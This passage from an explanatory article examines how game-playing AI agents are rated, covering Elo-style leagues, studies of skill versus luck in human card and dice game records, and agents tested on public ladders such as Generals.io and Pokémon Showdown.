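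Game Arena also includes Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote while two secretly play as werewolves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found Elo misleading for this game because it mixes a model's skill with how often its randomly assigned roles win. They instead estimated each model's contribution in each role from about 31,000 games. The result appears on the public leaderboard as an "Equilibrium Rating" (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

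By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues had combined ten games into a single Elo-style list of 39 models. The games include poker, bargaining and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. They use one Bradley–Terry fit for all ten games and give each game equal total weight. They treat a model with a changed setup as a new player.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads at 424, 63 points ahead of the next model, which gives it an expected score of 59% against that model. This figure is an average over ten games and a weak guide to any one of them. In the first release of the list, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other, yet Sol won their poker matches 118–82.

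The combined list reduces each 100-hand poker match to a win, draw or loss, so it discards the number of chips won. It also needs many matches. The scheduler used an average of 79 matches per pair in poker and 12 in chess, partly because the organisers had set a higher limit for poker. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the money spent running the models. The researchers checked the scheduler against a complete set of real games only in chess, which has neither chance nor hidden information.

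Smaller leagues use simpler methods. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) starts poker agents at 1500 with K = 32, which leaves about 53 points of noise in each rating however long they play. It also declares a draw when confidence intervals overlap, so two agents with a small but real difference may stay level indefinitely. Softmax's poker ladder includes Kuhn and Leduc, two games small enough to solve exactly. For these, Softmax can calculate an agent's exploitability, which is how much the agent would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Exploitability doesn't depend on which other agents have entered.

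Another approach is to test every agent against the same strong opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses a poker program that beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), and applies a statistical correction for luck. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that adding advice from expert players to GPT-5.5's prompts cut its losses on this benchmark from 132 to 57 mbb/h.

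Li and colleagues say their agents outperform Slumbot because Slumbot lost more to the same opponent. This doesn't establish who would win if their agents played Slumbot directly. An agent could defend well against a near-perfect opponent and still lose to Slumbot, just as Elo ratings can mislead when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

A league can make its scale easier to interpret by tying it to programs that anyone can run. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), language models write bots for StarCraft, a strategy game with fog of war. The September scores came from Elo ratings fitted to all games at once, scaled so that the best human-written bot, Stardust, scored 100 and a simple demonstration bot scored 0. The October edition, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), instead reports average win rates against human-written bots. Its top model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its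 games against the three strongest of these bots. Both scales have a clear meaning, but neither measures performance against human players.

### Why these ratings don't carry over to people

The rummy ratings show that the level of a bot-only rating means little. Each game only moves points from one program to the other, so the average stays at 1000. The four sensible programs average 1361 because Random and Defeat-Seeking have lost about 1,445 points between them. Without those two, the best program would be rated about 1041 instead of 1402 for the same play. Neither number indicates how it would do against a person rated 1400 on a rummy site.

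In Go, which has no chance or hidden information, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself and received an Elo rating of 5185. That rating was tied to human ratings mainly through earlier versions of AlphaGo that had played professionals. Against a person rated 3700 on the same scale, the Elo formula gives AlphaGo Zero odds of about 5,000 to 1. If its rating were 500 points too high, the odds would still be about 290 to 1, and the person would probably lose every game of a ten-game match in either case. Games against people can therefore confirm that such a program is far stronger than they are, but can't determine its rating precisely.

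Self-play can also raise a program's rating without making it much stronger against other opponents. Wise describes a rule from AlphaGo's training under which a new version replaced the old one if it won 55% of 400 games, which corresponds to a 35-point rating lead. Thirty replacements in a row would add more than 1,000 points to the rating, although each version had to beat only the one before it. Some of the gain could come from exploiting weaknesses that only the previous version had.

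Another difficulty is that people learn during the test. Angliss and colleagues' highest-rated Pokémon agent, BCFP, earned its rating of 1768 against ten opponents that never changed how they played. The researchers then had it play three people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But they report that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. They also trained new programs specifically to beat BCFP and three other top-rated agents, and these eventually won about 100% of their games.

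## Ratings recomputed from records of human card and dice games

Researchers can run the Elo calculation over years of old results, one game at a time, and check how well the ratings before each game predicted its result. Records of games between people reveal how much human players differ in skill, which simulations between programs can't. These records don't rate an AI agent directly, but they are needed to interpret its rating, because a 70-point lead over an average person is ordinary in chess and exceptional in some card games.

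### How far apart people are

Duersch and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. Lambrecht (2020), in *Essays on Empirical Game Theory*, counts about 4.25 million chess games from 2000 to 2016, 192,000 two-player poker tournaments and 28,000 Skat matches. The chess games came from the ChessBase database, not from online play, although Heidelberg University describes the data as more than four million online games of chess, poker and Skat. The study also covers backgammon, rummy, Yahtzee and other games from a European gaming site.

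The researchers start every player at zero and calculate ratings with many values of K. They keep the K that gives the smallest squared difference between expected and actual scores, and call the result a "best-fit" Elo. They measure skill by the standard deviation of the ratings among players with at least 25 matches. In a game of pure luck, the best K is close to zero and nobody's rating moves far. When the researchers replaced every result in three of their datasets with a coin flip, the standard deviation fell below one point.

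| Game | Best K | Spread, 25+ matches | Spread, 100+ matches | Top 1% against bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 104.1 | 278.9 | 296.2 | 99.9% |
| Chess | 57.0 | 171.7 | 188.3 | 99.3% |
| Chess, half the results coin flips | 12.0 | 44.9 | 56.8 | 79.4% |
| Rummy | 9.8 | 35.9 | 46.5 | 72.4% |
| Skat | Not given | 29.4 | 42.0 | 70.0% |
| Backgammon | 5.7 | 24.8 | 36.4 | 68.6% |
| Two-player poker | 4.9 | 22.9 | 30.8 | 66.9% |
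| Two-player Yahtzee | 4.4 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 65.5% |

The last column shows the win rate, predicted from the ratings, of a 99th-percentile player against a 1st-percentile player, among players with 25 or more matches. Duersch and colleagues conclude that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided 75% of its games. Skill still affects results in all of these games, since players' past results helped predict their later ones.

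These spreads help to interpret an agent's lead over people. An agent that wins 60% of its games against an average player leads that player by 70 points. In chess, that lead is 0.4 standard deviations, and about a third of regular players are at least as good as the agent. In two-player poker, it is three standard deviations. The highest-rated of the 1,883 poker regulars had 123 points, which predicts a 67% win rate against a player rated zero, and some of that rating was probably due to luck.

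### Ratings that haven't settled

Under the coin-flip model, replacing half the results with coin flips should cut the spread of chess ratings by about half, to around 80 points. The measured spread was 45. The lower K probably explains most of the difference. At K = 12, a rating takes about 40 games to move halfway from zero to its proper value, so after 25 matches it has moved only about a third of the way.

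Poker ratings move even more slowly. At K = 4.9, a rating takes about 98 tournaments to move halfway from its starting value to the player's true strength, but the median regular had played only 49 (Lambrecht 2020, *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*). That player's rating has moved about 30% of the way, and luck has added about 15 points of noise. The ratings are still moving, so their spread of 23 points may not be close to the spread of true strengths.

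Counting only players with at least 100 matches widens the spread of ratings by 10% in chess, 34% in two-player poker and 47% in backgammon. Poker's spread is still well below that of half-random chess, at 31 points compared with 57. But only 446 poker players and 111 Skat players have played that many matches, and people who play that much may not be typical.

An agent can play thousands of games, enough for its rating to settle. If the human ratings have not settled, comparing the agent's lead with their spread can make the agent look more exceptional than it is.

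### Match length, stakes and choice of opponent

The study compares one game of chess with one "match" in each other game, but matches vary in length. A poker match is a whole tournament, played until one player has all the chips. A Skat match on the gaming site had three to 12 deals. Lambrecht notes that German courts treat Skat as a game of skill in tournaments of at least 36 deals. If rating gaps grow with the square root of match length, going from 12 deals to 36 would raise Skat's spread from 29 to about 51, above the 45 for half-random chess. The study's conclusion that Skat depends mainly on luck therefore applies to short matches.

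Poker formats differ even more. Lambrecht compared online tournaments that start with 1,500 chips per player with "hyper turbo" tournaments, which start with 500 and give players less time to think:

| Two-player format | Entry fee | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Omaha, regular | $3.50 | 28.6 |
| Texas hold'em, regular | $3.50 | 22.9 |
| Omaha, hyper turbo | $3.50 | 6.7 |
| Texas hold'em, hyper turbo | $3.50 | 5.4 |
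| Texas hold'em, hyper turbo | $60 | 4.8 |

With fewer chips, players often bet everything before any shared card is revealed, so luck plays a larger part. But slow-moving ratings may exaggerate the difference. Lambrecht fitted a separate K for each format but didn't list the values. If the best K for hyper turbo hold'em was 1, the rating of the median regular, who played 55 matches, would have moved only 8% of the way from zero to its true level.

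Fixed-limit hold'em, which restricts bet sizes, had a spread of 55.8. That is above the spread for half-random chess, but fewer than 40 players had enough matches to be counted. The result is too uncertain to show that fixed-limit poker takes more skill, though it is a reason not to apply one figure to every kind of poker.

Lambrecht suggests that people who choose higher stakes may have more experience and play closer to the best strategy, which would make them more alike and could explain the narrower spread of ratings at $60. Both groups' ratings are centred on zero, so they can't be used to compare the groups' strength. An agent rated +20 against $3.50 players could be much weaker than one rated +20 against $60 players.

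The spread can also be narrow when neither player gets better dice. In the study's Yahtzee games, the site gave both players the same predetermined rolls, so two people who made the same choices would get the same score, but the spread was only about 21 points. Some luck remained, because a choice could turn out well or badly depending on the next roll, but the players may also have made similar choices most of the time.

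In two-player poker, the average rating gap between opponents was 1.32 times the spread, compared with 0.66 times in chess. Lambrecht explains that chess players mostly meet people of similar strength, while poker players look for weak opponents. An agent that looked for weak opponents could have a high win rate without being especially strong. An Elo rating corrects for this if the opponents' ratings are accurate.

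### Ludo and the slope of the curve

A spread alone doesn't show whether Elo's formula predicts results correctly. In December 2025, Maitra and colleagues tested its predictions on a much larger record of 4,640,765 two-player Ludo games, which 320,978 people played online over two and a half months in 2024. This version leaves room for skill because a player may have as many as 12 possible moves, from three dice and four tokens.

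The researchers tried twelve settings, combining four sets of K-factors with three rules for when to lower a newcomer's K. The prediction score, F1, ranged only from 0.548 to 0.554. One of the best settings used a K of 60 for a player's first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 after that. Roughly halving all three values gave the same score.

F1 is a poor way to choose K because it counts only whether the predicted player won. A model that gives the favourite a 51% chance of winning gets the same credit as one that gives a 90% chance. The squared error that Duersch and colleagues used distinguishes between them. Also, none of the twelve settings used a K below 8, while the best values in the Heidelberg data were 5.7 for backgammon and 4.4 for Yahtzee. The best K for Ludo may therefore lie outside the range that Maitra and colleagues tested.

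Next, they fitted a curve relating the rating gap to the chance of winning. Its slope was 0.0046 per rating point, while Elo's formula assumes ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576. The fitted slope is 80% of Elo's, so a player with a 400-point lead would win about 86% of the time instead of 91%. The table compares both curves with the share of winners that the fitted model predicted correctly:

| Rating gap | Games | Winners predicted correctly | Range under Elo's formula | Range under the fitted slope |
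|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 934,529 | 52% | 50–54% | 50–53% |
| 30–60 | 824,456 | 55% | 54–59% | 53–57% |
| 60–100 | 905,680 | 59% | 59–64% | 57–61% |
| 100–200 | 1,244,662 | 66% | 64–76% | 61–72% |
| 200–500 | 329,425 | 75% | 76–95% | 72–91% |

Favourites rated 200 to 500 points above their opponents did slightly worse than Elo's formula predicts, even at 200 points. But their win rate kept rising as the gap grew, with no sign of the ceiling that coin-flip luck would produce.

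Noise in the ratings flattens the slope, because part of a large rating gap is usually luck in earlier games. The dice themselves don't necessarily flatten it, since ratings in a luckier game move closer together until the predicted results match the actual ones.

By a rough calculation, noise could account for the whole difference. At K = 16, the noise in a settled rating has a standard deviation of about 37 points, as derived earlier, so the noise in the gap between two players has one of about 53. The game counts in the table fit a bell curve of gaps with a standard deviation of about 112. Noise would then make up 53²/112², or 22%, of the variance in gaps, and would reduce the slope by the same share, to about 0.0045. The calculation ignores newcomers, although the average person in the record had played only 29 games. Newcomers' ratings have extra noise from the higher K, but they also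 haven't had time to move far from 1000.

### The same Ludo with bots

Maitra and colleagues also simulated 184,000 games between seven Ludo bots, using the same K settings. The fitted slope was 0.0056, or 97% of Elo's. The bots' ratings had a standard deviation of about 450 points, so noise of 37 points was almost irrelevant. The bot games involved no less luck than the human games, so the result supports the noise explanation.

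| Bot | How it chooses moves | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Pair | Fixed rules that favour safe squares and moving tokens in pairs | 1393 |
| Aggressive | Fixed rules that favour captures and bringing one token home at a time | 1391 |
| Full Information | Simulates games to the end for every available move | 1385 |
| Naive | Moves its first active token with the first available roll | 1007 |
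| Limited Information | Simulates games, but considers only the first available roll | 993 |
| Random | Chooses a token and a roll at random | 775 |
| Defeat-Seeking | Looks for the move most likely to lose | 60 |

The F1 score was 0.87 for the bots and 0.55 for people. Maitra and colleagues attribute the difference to the bots' consistent decisions and to human inconsistency and moods. They add that the human data came from soon after the game's release, when skill levels hadn't stabilised, and that some new players had probably learned elsewhere.

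The bots' unequal strength probably explains more of the difference. If every pair of bots played equally often, their final ratings predict that the favourite would win about 85% of games, close to the reported score, because most games would be mismatches. The ratings barely help predict the winner between any two of the top three bots, even though these bots are as consistent as the others. People, by contrast, mostly played opponents within 100 points of their own rating.

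The bots' ratings can't be compared with the top human rating of 1452, because none of the bots played a human.

### A rating system for Skat

Edelkamp proposed a Skat rating that accounts for luck in the deal. The player who wins the bidding becomes the declarer and plays alone against the other two. The declarer usually picks up the two leftover cards, called the skat, and discards two cards before play begins.

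Skat tournaments normally use the extended Seeger score over a series of 36 deals. A declarer gains the value of the game plus 50 points for a win and loses twice the value plus 50 for a loss, in which case each opponent gains 40. For example, suppose a player wins eight games as declarer and loses one, for a net game value of 273, and the opponents lose four games as declarer. The player scores 273 + 350 + 160 = 783.

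Edelkamp's system adds up the three players' scores for the series and divides the total in proportion to their ratings. Each player's share is the expected score:

$$E_i = R_i\,\frac{S_0+S_1+S_2}{R_0+R_1+R_2}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + K(S_i-E_i)$$

Suppose three players rated 1500, 750 and 750 score 1200, 800 and 800 in a series. The first player has half the rating points and so should score half of the 2800 total, or 1400, while the others should score 700 each. With K at 0.02, the first player's rating falls by 4 to 1496, despite winning the series, and the others' ratings each rise by 2 to 752.

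This isn't an Elo rating in the usual sense, because it depends on the ratio of the ratings and not their difference. If all three players had 1,000 more points, the first player's expected score would be only 1167, and the same result would raise that player's rating slightly. The ratings also don't give a player's probability of winning, which Edelkamp accepts so that they match the familiar tournament score.

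The method needs a long series of deals because the players' combined score can be negative over a short one. If a declarer loses a single game worth 24 points, the declarer scores −98 and each of the two opponents scores 40, for a total of −18. Dividing a negative total among the players according to rating would give the best player the lowest expected score. Over 36 deals, the total is almost always positive.

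Edelkamp reports that opinions on the starting value range from 800 to 1000, and suggests using a newcomer's average score from the first few series.

### How little the Skat ratings moved

Edelkamp tested the system on 83,844 expert games in 2,329 series from an online server. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentile ratings was 23 points at K = 0.01 and 144 points at K = 0.08.

At K = 0.02, each series removes only about 1.3% of the error in a player's rating, so the rating takes about 52 series, or nearly 1,900 deals, to move halfway to its proper value. Edelkamp's lists number the players up to at least 663, which would mean an average of about ten series each. Ten series remove about an eighth of the error, so most players' ratings were still close to where they started.

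Luck could have produced most of the spread in the final ratings. Edelkamp lists ten series between the same three players, whose scores ranged from 15 to 1536. Their scores deviated from expectation with a standard deviation of about 350 points. At K = 0.02, a deviation of that size moves a rating by 7 points in one series and about 22 over ten. The middle 80% of the final ratings covered only 45 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.

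### Correcting for the cards

Edelkamp tried two corrections for luck. One divides the value of a game by the declarer's relative hand strength. If an average hand for that type of game is worth 8.72 strength points and the declarer's is worth 9.5, the ratio is 1.09, and a score of 86 falls to 79. In the tests, the ratio used the declarer's estimated chance of winning instead of strength points. The other correction counts every game as 41 points, the average value, so that a few high-value games can't decide a series.

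| Correction at K = 0.02 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 829 | 874 | 45 |
| Hand strength | 828 | 875 | 47 |
| Equal game values | 831 | 871 | 40 |
| Both | 830 | 875 | 45 |

The corrections hardly changed the spread. Edelkamp observed that five players' rating curves became slightly smoother and concluded that ratings settled after fewer series, but had not yet measured the benefit statistically. A direct test would be to check whether corrected ratings predict players' later scores better than uncorrected ones.

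The hand-strength correction also penalizes a declarer less for losing with a strong hand than with a weak one, although losing with good cards should count as worse play. This happens because Edelkamp's rule, as written, divides the game value by the same ratio whether the declarer wins or loses. A declarer who loses a 48-point game normally drops 96 points in game value. With a hand 20% stronger than average, the loss is only 80 points, and with one 20% weaker, it is 120.

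Subtracting the result that the hand should produce on average would avoid this. Edelkamp (2021), in *On the Power of Refined Skat Selection*, gives a suitable formula, which the Skat program uses for choosing games and discards. If V is the game value and W the chance of winning, the expected score is

$$C = (50+V)W - (50+2V)(1-W)$$

For a 48-point game with an 80% chance of winning, C is 49. Subtracting C changes the score for a win from 98 to 49 and the score for a loss from −146 to −195. With a 95% chance, a win would count as only 12 points and a loss as −232. In both cases, a declarer who wins exactly as often as predicted gains nothing on average.

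The estimate of W should come from the cards before the declarer discards. Edelkamp's estimate includes the discards and the type of game, both of which depend partly on skill. The declarer can discard two of twelve cards in 66 ways, and Edelkamp notes that a poor choice often makes a game unwinnable. A declarer who discards well raises W, and the correction then counts the improvement as luck.

The correction adjusts only the games a player declares, so even a perfect estimate for the declarer's hand would leave some luck in the scores. A player who never gets cards worth bidding on can score only when an opponent loses, and the correction does not change that player's score.

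### Human deals replayed by an AI

Edelkamp also had a Skat program play the deals from the human games. Of the 81,897 deals in the results, the AI declarers won 71,162 (about 87%) and the human declarers won 68,620 (about 84%). The AI won 8,900 deals that the humans lost, and the humans won 6,358 that the AI lost. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both sides played the same deals, so neither got better cards overall.

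But the human declarers had faced two human defenders, while the AI declarers faced two copies of themselves. Edelkamp describes the test as AI self-play, and the replays in *On the Power of Refined Skat Selection* used three identical bots. The extra wins could have come from weak defence by the AI just as well as from strong play by the declarer.

The defence did affect results in a related test. In *Knowledge-Based Paranoia Search in Trick-Taking*, Edelkamp (2021) gave a program a search for ways to win however the unseen cards are distributed. The program replayed 50,000 human games with the search switched on or off separately for the declarer and the defenders, and the number of declarer wins changed with the defenders' setting.

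The original replay contains a partial check on the defence. Edelkamp also calculated who would win each deal if everyone could see all the cards and played perfectly:

| Winner with all cards visible | Deals | Human declarers won | AI declarers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarer | 58,970 | 53,905 (91%) | 57,588 (98%) |
| Defenders | 22,927 | 14,715 (64%) | 13,574 (59%) |

On deals where perfect defence would have beaten the declarer, the AI declarers won less often than the human ones. If poor defence alone explained the AI's extra wins, we would expect to see them on these deals too. The AI's advantage came entirely from deals that a declarer could win against any defence, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes with winning positions.

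This is only moderate evidence. The AI declarers could have been worse than people at exploiting defenders' mistakes, which would hide a weak defence. The comparison also depends on the open-card calculation being equally relevant to both sides. If the calculation used the AI's discards, for example, it would match the AI's results more closely.

Like the count of wins, the average score can be raised by either good declarers or bad defenders. The AI players averaged 996 points per series, close to the 1,000 that Edelkamp considers strong play at an evenly matched table. For a game of average value, a declarer's win gives the three players a combined 91 points and a loss gives them −52, so each extra declarer win raises the average score per player by about 48 points. The AI's additional wins come to about 1.1 per series, which adds about 53 points to each player's score.

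The replay can't put the AI on the human rating list either, because the AI played only copies of itself in the replayed games. Edelkamp had recorded only a few games between the AI and people.

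## AI agents on public ladders against human players

Unlike Edelkamp's Skat program, an agent on a public ladder earns a rating on the same list as people. Its opponents have many different styles, and the researchers don't choose them. But these opponents also open second accounts, take weeks off and play when they're tired, all of which affects the agent's rating.

### Two months on Generals.io

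From 8 April to 8 June 2026, Straka and colleagues ran their agent on the Generals.io one-against-one ladder. The same version of the network played throughout, running on a laptop and using two accounts to collect games twice as fast. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%), not counting 31 games in which the site matched the two accounts against each other.

The site calculates ratings with OpenSkill and displays a cautious score, like TrueSkill's, as a number of stars. The agent won less often against people with more stars:

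| Human opponents | Games | Agent won |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 stars | 346 | 88.4% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |

The overall win rate therefore depends on who was queueing. Two people, Mithraaaa and Kongbai, played 379 of the 1,069 games against humans. If they had not played that spring, the agent's overall win rate could have been quite different, even with the same quality of play.

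The results against the best individuals are more informative. By 20 September the agent had a 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and a 32–18 record against shimatetsu, who reached the same top human rating during the two months. Mithraaaa had more than 250 games to find a weakness but won only about a quarter of them. The record against shimatetsu is less decisive because it is consistent with a true win rate just above 50%.

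One of the agent's accounts came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the test, by 2.7 to 20.4 stars. The ten results aren't independent, because a rating carries over from one week to the next. In seven of the ten weeks, the best other account belonged to Mithraaaa or shimatetsu.

Playing often also raises a player's stars, so the agent's lead could have come partly from playing far more games than its rivals. Straka and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting a curve to the agent's win rate against people with different numbers of stars. They estimated that it would win half its games against someone with 132 stars, with a 95% interval from 120 to 151. This is an extrapolation, because no human had more than 109 stars. When they used only opponents with at least 90 stars, the estimate was 123, with an interval from 108 to 217.

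### Re-rating the whole ladder

The site doesn't publish the uncertainty behind each player's stars, so outsiders can't reproduce its ratings exactly. Straka and colleagues downloaded all 173,776 ranked games from the two months, played by 14,616 players, and calculated new ratings. They started everyone at 1500 and updated the ratings in the order in which the games finished.

First, the researchers merged accounts that belonged to the same player: two for the agent, three for Mithraaaa, two for shimatetsu and six for a player called I Got Smoke. They relied on confirmation from the owners rather than similar names or results, so any unconfirmed alternate accounts are still separate.

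Merging accounts matters because a person with three accounts has three chances to reach the highest rating by luck, and each rating has fewer games in which to settle. However, merging assumes that one person with one level of skill played on all of the accounts, which would be wrong if a friend had borrowed one.

The agent came first with all three K-factors that the researchers tried:

| K | Agent's rating | Lead over next player | Chance another player is at least as high | Same, counting only players with 100+ games |
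|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2003 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2128 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 2305 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The rating leads agree well with the direct results. Winning 73.8% of games against Mithraaaa corresponds to a rating gap of 180 points, and winning 64% against shimatetsu corresponds to a gap of 100.

The agent's own rating, however, rises by 300 points as K goes from 10 to 40. The average player in these records had only about 24 games, which move a rating less than a third of the way from 1500 to its proper value at K = 10, and about three-quarters of the way at K = 40. With a small K, most players' ratings are still close to 1500, which holds down the rating of anyone who beats them. An agent rating of 2003 or 2305 therefore means little without the value of K.

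Slow-moving ratings also left some of the agent's rivals underrated. A person whose true level is 400 points above the starting rating would still be rated roughly 95 points too low after 100 games at K = 10. The agent had played 1,147 games and no longer had this problem, while the next most active player in the top ten had played 403. So K = 10 gives the result with the highest confidence, but it also favors the agent over less active people.

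### How the resampling works

Straka and colleagues estimated the chances in the table from how much the ratings would have changed if the two months had gone a little differently. They drew 62 days at random from the 62-day window, with repeats allowed, so one day might appear three times and another not at all. On average, each draw leaves out about 37% of the days.

The computer then put the selected games back in their original order, reset everyone to 1500 and recalculated all the ratings. It compared the agent with the highest-rated other player. It did this 20,000 times for each K, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent had no lead.

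Sampling whole days keeps related games together. Someone who plays ten games in an evening may be tired for all of them, or may meet the same opponent five times. Sampling the games one by one would treat them as independent and make the ratings look more certain than they are.

The lead is about the same at K = 40 as at K = 10, but the noise is about twice as large. This noise matters a great deal because the agent is compared with the highest of more than 14,000 other ratings, and somebody is nearly always on a lucky run. At K = 20, the agent's strongest rival in 43% of the resampled histories was a person who had played only 50 to 100 games and had a good stretch.

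Counting only rivals with at least 100 games cuts the chance at K = 20 from 6% to 3%. The researchers chose this threshold after the fact, but they also published results for other thresholds. A threshold of 50 games made little difference.

The method probably overstates the uncertainty at larger values of K. At K = 20, the middle 95% of the resampled leads ran from −33 to +216, and the midpoint of that range, 92, is well below the actual lead of 137. Each resampled history adds new luck to the luck already in the real results, which tends to raise the highest of thousands of rival ratings more than the agent's rating.

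Straka and colleagues write that the agent is the strongest player "with over 95% confidence in five of the six" settings, which are three versions of Elo and three of OpenSkill. This is true only if the comparison excludes people with fewer than 100 games. With everyone included, the confidence for Elo with K = 20 is just under 95%.

### OpenSkill and players who stop playing

The researchers also recalculated everyone's ratings with OpenSkill, using three assumptions about how much a player's skill can change between games. The agent led the next player by 8.8, 10.7 and 13.2 points. By OpenSkill's formula, these leads correspond to winning roughly 67% to 75% of games against that player, close to the Elo result.

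OpenSkill estimates the uncertainty in each player's rating, so this version needs no resampling. The researchers treated each player's true skill as a bell curve around the estimate and calculated the chance that the agent was more skilled than all 571 rivals with at least 100 games. It came to between 97.7% and 99.3%.

This calculation assumes that a player's rating doesn't become less certain while they are inactive. The site takes away about one star per day after two days of inactivity. It doesn't explain how, but increasing the uncertainty would have this effect, because stars are the mean minus three times the uncertainty. Straka and colleagues therefore tried adding a third of a point to a player's uncertainty for each idle day after the second. With this rule, the chance that the agent was the best of the group fell to between 65.4% and 72.2%.

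The drop is so large because a rival's chance of really being the better player rises with the rival's uncertainty, and these chances add up over hundreds of rivals. Suppose a rival is 8.8 points behind the agent and both have an uncertainty of 2. The chance that the rival is really better is about 0.1%. After two weeks without a game, the rival's uncertainty is 6 and the chance is about 8%. After 32 days, the chance is about 24%, even though nobody has played a game or gained any skill.

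The researchers chose the rule because it reduced their typical error in matching the site's recorded stars from 1.69 to 1.36 stars. But the share of ratings they matched exactly stayed at 69%. Even if the site does use this rule, its purpose may be to get people to log in, not to measure how quickly they lose or gain skill. A month's break creates some doubt, but probably less than the rule implies, so 98% is too high and 70% is probably too low.

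The agent still had the highest estimated skill under every version of the calculation. This and its records against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are good evidence that it was stronger than anyone who played regularly on the ladder that spring. The size of its lead is less clear, but 100 to 180 Elo points would fit most of the results.

### A peak of 1492 and a level of about 1380

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent for the two-against-two Pokémon battles that Angliss and colleagues also studied. Each player secretly picks four of their six Pokémon to use. The agent played on Pokémon Showdown's best-of-three ladder against people with an average rating of about 1320.

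Yu ran the agent twice, each time on a new account that started at 1000. The second version searched further ahead and took a median of 23 seconds per decision, compared with 2.7 seconds for the first:

| | Quick search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Sets won and lost | 44–31 | 45–30 |
| Games won and lost | 95–84 | 98–77 |
| Final rating | 1376 | 1397 |
| Final GXE | 73.7 | 71.9 |

The first account reached a rating of 1492, which put it in the format's top 500, but it dropped out within ten sets. Both accounts kept returning to between 1350 and 1400, which Yu reports as the agent's strength, along with a GXE of 72 to 74.

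A player's rating on any given day is their true level plus some luck, so the highest rating in a long record comes from a day when the luck was unusually good. A longer record is likely to include an even luckier day. A player's peak rating therefore tends to rise with the number of games even if the player never improves, as in the backgammon simulations by Zare and Stocks.

The agent's peak rating of 1492 was higher than its overall results support. It won 89 of its 150 sets (59%) against opponents averaging 1320, which corresponds to a rating of about 1386, with a 95% interval of roughly 1327 to 1443. A player whose true level was 1492 would have won about 73% of the sets. If Showdown's K were 40, the noise in the rating would have a standard deviation of 59 points, and the peak would be two standard deviations above the account's final rating.

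A third run, with stronger teams, shows that stopping at a high point can be misleading. The agent won 52 of its first 81 sets and reached a rating of 1415. It then lost 33 of the next 61, including a stretch of 4 wins and 12 losses. Yu checked the software, the teams and the opponents' ratings and found no explanation except chance. A researcher who had stopped after 81 sets could have reported a win rate of 64%, compared with 56% for the whole run.

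The same noise makes real improvements hard to detect. When the two versions of the agent played each other, the one with the longer search won 59.6% of 256 games, a gap of about 67 Elo points. If that gap had carried over to people, the agent's win rate in single games should have risen from 53% to about 62%, but it rose to 56%. With fewer than 180 games in each run, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the ladder results are compatible with both the full improvement and no improvement. The version with the longer search also had the higher Elo on the site but the lower GXE, so the two ratings rank the versions in opposite order.

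The agent's win rate in sets was much lower than its GXE because the site mostly matched it with opponents near its level. Yu's figures can't be compared with ratings from Showdown's other ladders, because each format has its own player population and this one rates sets instead of single games.

### When strong players have weak accounts

In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), Grigsby, Xie and colleagues tested agents on Showdown's ladders for the four oldest versions of the game, between December 2024 and March 2025. They note that Showdown's Elo is intentionally noisy, so they relied on Glicko and GXE. Even so, one agent's rating fell for a reason unrelated to how it played.

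The researchers' best agent reached a Glicko rating of 1761 and a GXE of 79.9% on the ladder for the first version. At the time, a tournament lasting several weeks required its participants, many of them among the best players, to compete on new accounts. The researchers had been avoiding the tournament, and when they stopped, the agent's rating fell over its next 100 games. They reported the lower final figures.

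The tournament filled the upper part of the ladder with experts who had beginners' ratings. Suppose one of them is as good as the agent but has a new account rated 1500. Under Elo's formula, an agent rated 1761 should win 82% of their games. It wins only half, so it loses rating points when its rating should have stayed the same. Glicko gives less weight to an opponent with an uncertain rating, which roughly halves the loss in this example. Some loss remains because the system has no information showing that the new player is an expert.

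So the agent's published rating also depended partly on when the researchers queued. An agent that avoided the tournament would have kept a higher rating than an identical agent that didn't.

Alternate accounts are common on these ladders even without a tournament. Grigsby and colleagues say that many of the low-rated usernames their agents faced belonged to experienced players. They place their best agent in the top 10% of active usernames, which isn't the same as the top 10% of people. An expert with four neglected accounts adds four low-rated usernames that an agent can easily outrank, even though the expert is much harder to beat than those ratings suggest.

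Researchers add to the problem when they open new accounts for their own agents. To its early opponents, Yu's agent was another strong player with a rating of 1000. The Generals.io test had the opposite problem. Earlier versions of the agent had used one of its two accounts, so that account's official rating didn't start fresh. The re-rating solved this by ignoring everything before 8 April.

### Earlier agents in StarCraft, Stratego and mahjong

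In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in StarCraft II, a fast game with fog of war. Grandmaster is the league for the top 200 players in each region, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the players on the official ladder. But a league is a coarse measure of skill, because Grandmaster includes both professionals who can win major tournaments and people who would have little chance against them.

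DeepNash, another DeepMind program, played Stratego on the online platform Gravon in April 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that it won 42 of 50 ranked matches over two weeks. Its rating of 1799 put it third for the year, behind players rated 1868 and 1831, and also third on the list that goes back to 2002.

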